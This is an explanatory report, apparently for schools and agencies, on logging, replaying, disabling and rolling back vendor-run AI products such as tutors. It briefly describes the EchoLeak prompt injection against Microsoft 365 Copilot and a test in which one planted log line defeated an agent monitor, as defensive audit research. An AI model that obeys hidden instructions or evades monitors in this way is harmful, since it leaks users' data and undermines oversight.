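# How institutions log, reconstruct, switch off and roll back the AI systems they deploy

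## What are operator-level controls, and why do institutions need them?

Schools, universities, hospitals and public agencies mostly subscribe to AI products, such as tutoring chatbots, note-taking assistants and drafting tools, that other companies build and run on their own computers. An operator-level control is a setting or record in such a product that the institution itself can use, such as a switch that an administrator can flip or a log that a head teacher can open without asking the company. The company keeps other controls for itself and gives some to individual users.

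When a chatbot gives a pupil bad advice, the parents complain to the school. The school then has to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, even though the software, most of the records and most of the switches belong to somebody else. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of how bias in language models changes over time, Facchini (2026) points out that accountability normally rests on the unstated assumption that whoever has to explain a system also decides when it changes. That assumption fails when an institution buys a model from a provider. Operator-level controls give the institution back some control over the system it has to explain.

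### Four parties to one chatbot

The model developer trains the language model, the program that produces the text. The vendor builds a product around the model and supplies it to the institution. The institution deploys the product, and the user, such as a student or a nurse, types into it. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it sells ChatGPT directly to universities.

Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, is an example of how the roles divide. Khan Academy lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and the model gateway OpenRouter among the companies that process personal data for its AI features. The list does not show which of them handled a given question.

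Teachers can open any student's past Khanmigo conversations and get an email when the moderation system flags one, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?* Parents can read their own child's transcripts. However, the company does not store the images children upload, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?*, so parents see only a short AI-written description, even when an image set off a warning. Alerts about the most serious content, such as violent threats, also go to administrators the district has listed. Khan Academy bases those alerts on a high-confidence score from OpenAI's moderation tool, so what reaches the district office depends partly on software that neither the school nor Khan Academy wrote.

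Teachers can change less. Khan Academy's *How do I disable or turn off Khanmigo for my students?* describes a "Focus mode" that switches the tutor off for chosen students for up to four hours, after which it comes back on automatically. That is long enough for an exam but too short for an investigation that takes a week.

| Party | In the Khanmigo case | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
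| Model developer | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others | The text that the vendor sends to its model | The model, how it runs, when it retires |
| Vendor | Khan Academy | Conversations, flags, its own settings | The instructions to the model, the choice of model, what to store, which controls schools get |
| Institution | The school or district | Transcripts, flagged conversations, alerts | Which administrators get alerts; whether chosen students have the tutor for the next few hours |
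| User | The student | Their own conversation | What they type |

The operator-level controls are those in the institution's row.

### What the law and the industry call them

In "operator-level control," "operator" means the institution, but under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects children under 13, it means the company the institution contracts with. The official definition, in eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, covers anyone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects personal information from its users, or has someone else collect it. It excludes nonprofits that are exempt from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, so a tutor from a nonprofit may not count as an operator.

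Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals who reach Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. By that definition, the vendor is again the operator. The EU's AI Act defines the term more broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors. Under the Act, the school is a "deployer", and a vendor that builds on another company's model is a "downstream provider". A district that signs a contract giving "the operator" access to the logs should check which definition the contract uses.

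European data protection law classifies the same parties differently, by what each does with personal data. The controller decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles it on the controller's behalf and instructions, and a subprocessor is a company that the processor brings in. When a school assigns a chatbot to its pupils, the school is ordinarily the controller, the vendor is its processor and the model developer is a subprocessor. Khan Academy also uses the term "subprocessor" for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A vendor that used pupils' conversations for its own purposes would become a controller for that use.

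American vendors often describe a similar relationship without using the European terms. MagicSchool, which supplies AI tools to schools, says in its terms that it provides its student services "at the direction, and subject to the control, of an Educational Institution", and it relies on the school for the consent that COPPA requires. In both the European and American systems, the school has to answer for records that the vendor may hold.

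### From a student's message to an answer

When a student asks an AI tutor why fractions need a common denominator, the question is only part of the prompt, the text that goes into the model. The vendor's software puts a system prompt before the question. It contains standing instructions that the student does not normally see, such as to give hints before answers or to stay on the subject of mathematics. Changing the system prompt changes the behaviour of the whole product without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

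The software may also add relevant documents to the question, a step called retrieval. MagicSchool supplements its models with curriculum guidance and current teaching standards. An out-of-date document can lead to a wrong answer even when the model is sound.

If a task needs something outside the model, such as a web search or a calendar entry, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The software then returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a system that makes many tool calls to reach a goal, with little or no human approval between steps, and its actions can have lasting effects, such as sent emails or changed files. Memory is information that the product saves from one conversation and inserts into later ones, so a false note about a student can affect answers weeks later.

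A single message may pass through more than one model. In Anthropic's promotional interview *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, MagicSchool's staff describe sending student messages to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt to check only for signs of self-harm or mental distress. A separate Claude-based tool writes the reply. If the moderation system flags the message, the teacher gets an alert in the product, and school or district administrators decide whether an email goes out too. To find out why a worrying message triggered no alert, a school would need records of both the moderation check and the conversation.

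All of this happens inside the institution's tenant, its separately administered area of the vendor's service. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* describes a typical arrangement. The organisation's administrator may be able to read, export, retain and delete the conversations in a managed account, and can turn features off for everyone or for certain groups. The administrator normally cannot access the same student's personal account, even on the same laptop, and switching between the two accounts does not transfer chats or settings.

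### Four things to ask after an incident

Suppose now that a parent reports that the tutor gave their child dangerous advice about dieting last Tuesday. The school will want to know:

- What happened? Logging answers this, by recording the exchange, the settings in force and who has since opened the record.
- Can we see it happen again? Replay means playing back the recorded conversation, or running the same inputs through the system once more to find out whether the advice recurs.
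- Can we stop this part? Feature-level disabling would switch off open-ended chat, say, and leave the mathematics exercises running. The dispute over Google search in schools is about this ability.
- Can we go back? Rollback returns the system to an earlier state, such as last month's model version or a memory without the false note.

These capabilities depend on each other. A school cannot rerun an exchange if nobody kept the inputs, and it cannot ask for last month's configuration if nobody recorded what it was. If the school cannot disable a single feature, it must either leave a faulty one running while it investigates or take the whole tutor away from every class.

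### Why ordinary software administration falls short

For decades, IT departments have handled such problems by looking up the version number, reproducing the fault on a test machine and, if necessary, reinstalling the previous release. This routine works because organisations give each change to a component a version, test it and then explicitly adopt it, a discipline that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes in ordinary software supply chains. AI products that run on a vendor's servers undermine every step of this routine.

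Reproducing the fault is already difficult. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two students who ask the same question can get different answers. Removing this randomness does not fully solve the problem. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the probabilities themselves shift slightly between identical requests, because the computer processes each request in a batch with other people's and successive requests may run on different hardware. A tutor may therefore have misbehaved the first time even if it behaves well when someone repeats the request.

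The version number is unreliable too. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to retest them a year later. Providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the route used for the test. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its preference for start-up founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. That result comes from one model on a task very different from tutoring, so it should not be used to estimate the size of any shift in schools. The findings about contracts are more relevant to schools, since school vendors build on models from some of the same companies. Stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. In both cases where Facchini could check the notice actually given, the provider had promised six months and given three. No contract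 guaranteed that a model would stay stable. A school that tests a tutor in September therefore has no assurance that it will be running on the same model in June, and any notice from the developer goes first to the vendor.

Outsiders can detect some changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent a tiny prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, and compared the probabilities each endpoint returned. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. But their test cannot distinguish a new model from a new system prompt or new hardware. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. A school using a finished chatbot sees only the text, so it cannot run this test.

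Institutions sometimes have little say over a model change even when it is announced. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, assistants that people set up with their own instructions, until 3 April 2026. OpenAI then planned to move those assistants automatically to the closest newer model. A lecturer's tested course assistant would have kept its instructions but run on a different model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says administrators can enable older models that remain available, but only for a transition period.

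New AI functions also arrive inside products that an institution has already bought and approved. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list sixteen dated entries between 9 September and 26 October. One of them, on 17 September, gave administrators two weeks' warning that access to ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word would be on by default from 1 October. They could turn it off, and the institution's Microsoft administrators also had to allow the add-in, so either could block it. The defaults were not consistent. On 29 September OpenAI required Enterprise and Edu administrators to enable one new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, before anyone could use it. Eight days later it began rolling out GPT-6 in the Enterprise edition's chat under an existing access setting, with no new preview period for administrators. Somebody at the institution has to read these notes as they appear.

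Purchasing rules do not make up for this. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* that American school districts buy AI through processes designed for conventional software, although AI tools make probabilistic inferences and change after the sale. Thousands of districts negotiate separately with vendors, often without the expertise to assess the vendors' claims, and some sign contracts that limit their right to audit the product. The Federation wants states to write model clauses that secure audit rights and full disclosure of subprocessors, so that small districts do not have to negotiate these terms alone.

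## What must a log contain for an interaction to be reconstructed?

On 5 October, a 12-year-old girl doing a health assignment asks her school's AI tutor how to get fitter, and it advises her to skip breakfast and lunch. On 9 November, her mother writes to the school to ask why the tutor gave that advice and whether anyone at the school saw it at the time. The school can use the transcript to confirm the advice, but not to answer either question.

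### Content, access and configuration logs

A content log records what people typed, the files they uploaded, the results that tools returned and what the system produced. The school can use it to find the exact wording of the advice and to search for similar replies to other students.

An access log shows who opened or exported a record, and when. If the girl's teacher opened the conversation on 6 October, the school had a chance to act a month before the complaint. But nobody can tell from the access log what the advice was, or whether the teacher read as far as the sentence about breakfast.

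A configuration log shows which settings, features and model versions were in force at a given time, and who changed them. The settings page in an administrator's dashboard is a poor substitute because it shows only the current settings. Suppose an administrator turned off open-ended chat for the girl's year group on 20 October. Anyone who checks the dashboard in November will see that chat is off and may conclude that she got round a restriction, even if she used it before then.

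The school also has to match entries across the logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing every entry with a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, and an identifier for the model or component involved. If two systems' clocks differ by five minutes, nobody can tell whether a settings change stamped 16:05 in one came before or after a reply stamped 16:02 in the other.

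Different parties also hold different entries. The district's tenant may record what its own administrators changed, but only the vendor has the history of the system prompt. When the tutor uses an outside tool, the tool's provider keeps its own log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the deployer's log is more useful for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's log for the effects of the tool itself. If the tutor emailed a teacher, the vendor's log would show what led to the email and the mail server's log would show whether it arrived.

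### What the transcript leaves out

The table below covers the parent's complaint field by field. The findings in the middle column are invented, but each describes an ordinary way for such a product to fail.

| Missing from the transcript | What the full record might show | Wrong conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | That week's instructions did not mention diet or weight | The model ignored its instructions |
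| Retrieved documents | The advice came from an article on fasting for adults in the vendor's library | The model made it up |
| Memory | A saved note described the user as an 18-year-old wrestler, because her brother had used the account | The tutor gives this advice to 12-year-olds in general |
| Text that reached the model | The software had shortened the conversation and dropped her age | The model disregarded what she had typed |
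| Filter decisions | The moderation check ran, but the score fell just below the alert threshold | The teacher got an alert and ignored it |
| Model version | The vendor changed models on 19 October | The tutor answers well today, so the complaint is exaggerated |
| Settings in force | An update had switched on open-ended chat by default on 1 October | The teacher chose to allow it |
| Tool calls | The tutor tried to message the teacher and the call failed | The teacher received the message |
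| Approvals | The girl herself pressed "allow" | A member of staff approved the action |

Each mistake leads to the wrong repair. If the advice came from a retrieved article, a new model will probably repeat it, so the vendor needs to remove the article. The log must contain the passage as it stood, or a reference to a stored copy of that version, and not just the article's name, because somebody may have edited the article since October.

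The transcript can differ from the text that reached the model, and this is easy to overlook. When a conversation grows long, the software around the model may replace earlier turns with a summary, which is called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which automatic summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the constraints that users had set. The parent could therefore see her daughter's age near the top of the transcript even though the model had received a summary that omitted it.

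The moderation filter's log should record the score, the threshold, the filter's version and what happened to any alert. A score just under the threshold is a reason to reconsider the threshold. If there is no score, the filter may never have run. If the alert went to someone who left in August, the fault is in the district's own contact list.

The log must record tool calls in similar detail. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, an incident may come from a faulty tool, the wrong choice of tool, incorrect arguments or an inappropriate sequence of calls, and the log has to distinguish these. It also has to show which identity the agent used for each call. Opening a file with the student's own permissions raises a different problem from opening it through a service account with access to the whole district.

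Ezell and colleagues group these needs into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about tools. They want a separate log for each component, including every model and filter. An incident report would include the exact model and system version, redacted extracts from the logs, and non-sensitive settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Developers and deployers would also keep complete inputs and outputs, a change log for each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and would give these to investigators on request.

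Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Outside researchers found the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and both published accounts. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to separate the attacker's commands from the user's request, or had separated them and followed the attacker's commands anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the change log for the patch. A school that has only a vendor's summary of an incident would have much the same difficulty working out what went wrong.

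Ezell and colleagues also ask for reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before answering. A trace might contain the false assumption that the girl was an adult. But they caution that a trace does not always match the process that produced the answer, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the memory and the prompt.

### Five conditions for a defensible audit

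A long list of fields does not tell a school when it has enough. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, approach this by asking what an auditor should be able to conclude. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against alteration. Each element depends on one condition.

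Action recoverability means that the log records the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, whether the actions appear in the log, separately from fidelity, the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover. A log that lists every database query but omits the search terms and results has high coverage but low fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage (c) concerns the steps around an action, such as retries, refusals, approvals and hand-overs between agents. Suppose a filter blocked the tutor's first two replies to the girl and the software kept asking the model until a version got through. A log of only the delivered reply would look the same as the log of a run in which nothing was blocked. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of telling whether a step missing from the log never happened or was just not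 logged. Doing so may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

Policy checkability matters most when a district decides which fields to ask for. Checking a log against a rule such as "no open-ended chat for under-13s without a teacher's approval" has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the question is undecidable if a field the rule needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, however many entries the log contains. A district with five million logged messages but no approval field therefore cannot check this rule for any child.

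Attributing responsibility for an action requires a record of the whole chain, from the person or component that started it to the one that carried it out. Logs often record only the end of the chain, such as the program that sent an email. Even with detailed logs, finding the step that caused a failure is hard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2 per cent of cases.

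According to σ, evidence integrity underlies the other four, because an auditor cannot rely on a record that somebody may have rewritten. The paper distinguishes four levels of protection: none, an append-only log whose entries nobody can delete or reorder, a hash-chained log, and a signed log.

All five conditions are necessary because of how the paper defines a verdict, so their necessity is closer to a definition than to a finding. They are still a useful checklist. The main weakness for schools is that the paper treats privacy as a constraint on audit design rather than as a condition, even though every gain in fidelity means keeping more of what children typed.

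### The evidence behind the five conditions

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three separate pieces of evidence. None of them involves a school product.

As evidence of the problem, Nian and colleagues cite a report from Agent Audit, a program that scans source code for security flaws. It produced 617 findings across six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible, but the findings are security flaws rather than missing log fields, and their number does not measure how much of an incident anyone could reconstruct.

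The evidence on feasibility is stronger. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in the tests, but the researchers had selected those attacks, so the perfect score should not be expected to hold in real use. It also interfered with six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The delay is a more dependable result than the attack score, and it makes speed a poor reason to leave tool calls unlogged.

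Researchers have also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. They embedded a faint statistical signal in each agent's text and later used it to identify which agent had written each passage. In systems of four to six agents, they attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text fragments correctly. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The technique could not replace a log of the girl's conversation, because it works only if somebody has embedded the signal beforehand and it cannot show whether the system followed a policy.

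### Approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, observe that existing records of agents' actions rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. They base this on a single study, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in which Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) fed recorded agent runs into a monitor. A monitor is a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules such as "no deletion without prior approval".

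Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of events but no real timestamps. They are benchmarks that researchers built to study unsafe behaviour by agents, so the figures do not show how often commercial products omit approvals or timestamps.

One reason is that AgentDojo gives each agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. STAC does include several turns, and when Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages for language granting permission, they found it in 39 to 70 runs, depending on how strictly they searched. It came before the harmful step in only three runs. They also examined τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules require the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything, and found that the user had given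 permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. A vendor can therefore add an approval column to its log and have nothing to record in it if the product never asks for approval.

Without approvals or times, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. It flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, because ordinary tasks also involve sending emails and moving money. In a small demonstration using timestamps and a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, the monitor passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one made after 48 hours. The researchers wrote those logs themselves, so this is a proof of concept. The school would face the same problem of expired consent if a teacher had approved open-ended chat for one lesson and the girl was still using it that evening.

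Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for each event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before, the state after, and a trust domain, which marks how much the system should trust the origin of the information. They say all twelve are available to the surrounding software when it calls a tool.

### What current logging formats ask for

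A district could avoid drafting its own list if vendors followed a common standard. The most developed candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets shared names and formats for the records software produces as it runs. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation, the name of the AI provider and, where available, a conversation identifier. They list the requested model separately from the model that responded, which would help a school detect when a different model had been substituted without its being told. However, the field for the responding model is only recommended.

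The fields that the school needs most are optional. Under the conventions, the software should not record system instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are also opt-in. A vendor could follow the conventions and still have a log that shows only that a model answered somebody at 16:02 in 180 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and not what the answer was.

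This default makes sense because engineers use these records to find slow or broken components, and many of them have no legitimate reason to read children's conversations. For live systems with sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. Even if a vendor says it uses OpenTelemetry, a school should still ask whether the vendor has turned on content recording, where the content goes and who can open it.

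Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of format matters. They wrote software that records each transfer of information in an agent system, such as when text enters the prompt, a summary replaces earlier turns or the agent saves a memory. They then ran 240 multi-step tasks and introduced faults into half of them, including forged sources, dropped constraints and reused approvals.

| Log | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step located |
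|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that trace each piece of text back to its source cut the share of faulty steps the researchers could locate from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. The near-perfect score partly reflects the study's design, because they chose both the faults and the fields. The low scores for the simpler logs are more informative. Investigators cannot use a tool-call log to explain the tutor's advice about breakfast if the tutor never called a tool.

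OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and marked them as in development, and that it had made no official release by 21 August.

The planned international standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, is also unfinished. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. Both relate to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically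 throughout their lifetime. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. Until then, a contract that requires only "standard AI logging" leaves the vendor to decide what that means, so a district does better to list the fields.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Even if the vendor supplies all the fields, the parent and their lawyer may ask how the school knows that nobody edited them after the complaint.

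A hash function H turns a piece of data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Take three records, with an agreed starting value h(0):

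- Record 1: at 16:02 on 5 October the tutor sends its reply. h(1) = H(h(0), record 1).
- Record 2: at 16:03 the moderation check finishes and raises no flag. h(2) = H(h(1), record 2).
- Record 3: at 08:15 on 6 October the teacher opens the conversation. h(3) = H(h(2), record 3).

In November somebody changes record 2 to "flag raised, teacher alerted" to put the blame on the teacher. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different h(2), and so a different h(3), because h(2) goes into h(3). If the auditor has the original h(3), the mismatch exposes the change.

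The original h(3) has to be stored where the person making the change cannot reach it. A vendor that controls the whole log can alter record 2, recompute both hashes and hand over a chain that is still consistent. Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude the case in which whoever runs the store can rewrite it, but a school in a dispute with its vendor would worry about that case. A digital signature does not solve the problem if the vendor holds the signing key. A simple remedy is for the vendor to send the latest hash to the district every night. Each hash is only a few dozen characters long, but it lets the district detect any later change to the records before it.

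Someone could also delete record 3, the last in the log. Records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, so the loss could be detected only by checking against a copy of h(3) held elsewhere.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the software had not logged the moderation check, the chain would run directly from the tutor's reply to the teacher's visit, and every hash would be correct. The district could find such a gap only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as its own sign-in records or the model developer's request count.

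A hash chain also preserves false information just as well as true. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that trusted a payment recipient or email contact if the name had appeared earlier in the agent's records. Planting one line that looked like a directory entry defeated the check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A hash chain would have protected the planted line from alteration. When the rule instead required the entry to come from a lookup that the agent had actually made, the evasion rate in that test fell to zero, with no loss of detection.

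Deletion also needs some planning, because deleting a child's messages breaks the chain if it contains the messages themselves. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full text in a separate, access-controlled store and using keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, for identifiers in the audit record. If the chain holds only a keyed hash of each message, the vendor can delete the text when the law requires it without breaking the chain, but nobody can then reconstruct the message.

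### How much a district would have to store

If 10,000 students in a district each exchanged 20 messages with the tutor on each of 180 school days, which is heavy use, they would produce 36 million exchanges a year. Each exchange might create five audit records: the incoming message, the assembly of the prompt, the call to the model, the moderation check and the delivered reply. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so the district would accumulate about 94 gigabytes of them a year.

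The conversations themselves would add 72 gigabytes, at roughly 2,000 bytes for a question and its answer. The largest item is the full prompt, including system instructions, retrieved passages and earlier turns, which would take another 720 gigabytes if every prompt were saved whole at 20,000 bytes each. The vendor could avoid most of this by storing each version of the system prompt and each retrieved document once and referring to it by its hash. The total would therefore be between somewhat more than 166 gigabytes and about 890 gigabytes a year, before backups, and even the larger amount would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

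One two-megabyte photo of homework per student per week adds another 720 gigabytes over 36 school weeks. Agents that operate a web browser need even more storage, because an auditor needs to see the screens as they were. Shah and Kathrotia put the screenshots for a thousand recorded steps at hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, against half a megabyte for the text records. For a text-based tutor, though, disk space is no reason to leave out the system prompt or the filter's score. Storing the records is easier than meeting the legal duties that come with 36 million exchanges involving children, or finding the staff time to read even a small part of them.

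## Can a past interaction be replayed?

Suppose the vendor kept every field of the girl's conversation on 5 October and gives the school the record. Her mother then asks whether the tutor would tell another child to skip meals, and the vendor offers to replay the conversation. "Replay" can mean display, playback or rerunning, so the school should first ask what will run.

A display shows the school the stored messages, settings and alerts in order, without running the AI system again. This establishes what the record contains, but whether the record is accurate and complete depends on how the vendor made and protected it.

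In a playback, the vendor's software runs again, but whenever it calls the model or a tool, it gets the answer recorded on 5 October. This shows how the software handled those answers. If the software had cut the girl's age out of a long conversation, the same version should cut it again, and an engineer could find the step that removed it. Playback cannot show how often the model gives such advice, because the model never runs.

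In a rerun, the software sends the old inputs to a live model and gets a new answer. Enough reruns give an estimate of how often the current tutor recommends skipping meals, but they cannot establish what it told the girl in October.

Product names don't reliably show which of these a vendor means. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven tools for tracing AI agents and found none that could reconstruct a past run from a tamper-evident record. The closest was a "time travel" feature in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. It restarts from a saved point and then calls a live model, so everything after that point may differ from the original run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili develops a rival product, but it is still useful to ask any vendor whether its tool reconstructs the run from a record or calls the model again.

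### Why a rerun gives a different answer

The first cause is sampling, the random choice among possible next tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. The log may also record the wrong temperature. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that the logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero although the software had never sent the setting.

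Numerical differences remain even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from different text.

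*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) shows that the same question can get different answers mainly because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changes. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which the chip's many processors finish, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time. When the batch size changes, the software divides up the additions differently, which changes the results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the tutor's answer on a busy Monday morning could differ from its answer to the same question on a Sunday night.

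To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

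Only whoever runs the model can therefore avoid numerical differences, and doing so slows the model somewhat. Nine months later, *Causal Agent Replay* still described hosted models as varying at temperature zero, and measured how often a replay matched instead of guaranteeing a match. Sending a seed, the starting value for the random choices, does not solve the problem either. Khatchadourian advises recording the seed but not relying on it to make a remote service repeat its output.

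The remaining causes are changes to the system. The developer may have retired the model, or the vendor may have edited the system prompt or removed the article on fasting. A tool such as a web search may return different pages. The school may also change the system by testing from a new account, which is the easiest change to miss. If the bad advice came from the saved note about an 18-year-old wrestler, a test account without that note will get sensible answers every time.

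### How exact the match has to be

Small differences accumulate over a long answer. If each token matches the original with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that a 500-token answer matches in full is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61 per cent. For 2,000 tokens it is about 14 per cent. Real differences are less evenly spread, since most tokens are near certain and a few are close calls. In the Feynman test, the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000, which means that two answers picked at random would match in full less than 8 per cent of the time.

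The school does not need identical wording, though, to learn whether the tutor recommends skipping meals and whether an alert goes out. The advice and the alert can vary separately. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial cases. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, handled 50 data errors three times each. It reached the same decision in all three runs in 84 per cent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 per cent. Given a trade with a negative price, it quarantined the record every time, but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first run. A tutor that behaved like this could give three children the same advice and alert a teacher about only one of them.

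Agreement rates also depend on the number of runs. In Khatchadourian's illustration, a system gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time and one other answer the rest of the time. Three runs will all agree about 73 per cent of the time, but eight runs will all agree only about 43 per cent of the time. A vendor that reports an agreement rate should also report how many runs it made.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) show that whether a replay counts as a match depends on what is compared, even when no model runs. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs of an agent in AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone, email and music apps. In 42 runs, the replay matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches without the reset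 were trivial, since 25 of the 29 involved the expiry of login tokens, and 24 of those 25 still ended with the same database and test results.

The opposite happened in one case, where two reconstructions agreed on everything Liu and Lu had checked. The researchers then sent both the same password reset request and got the same reply, but the systems stored different reset codes because their hidden random states differed. A convincing replay on screen therefore does not guarantee that the next step will work as it originally did.

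### How many reruns make a test

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 2 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 33 per cent in 20 runs and about 95 per cent in 150. A teacher who tries the girl's question 20 times and sees nothing wrong has learned little about whether the fault exists.

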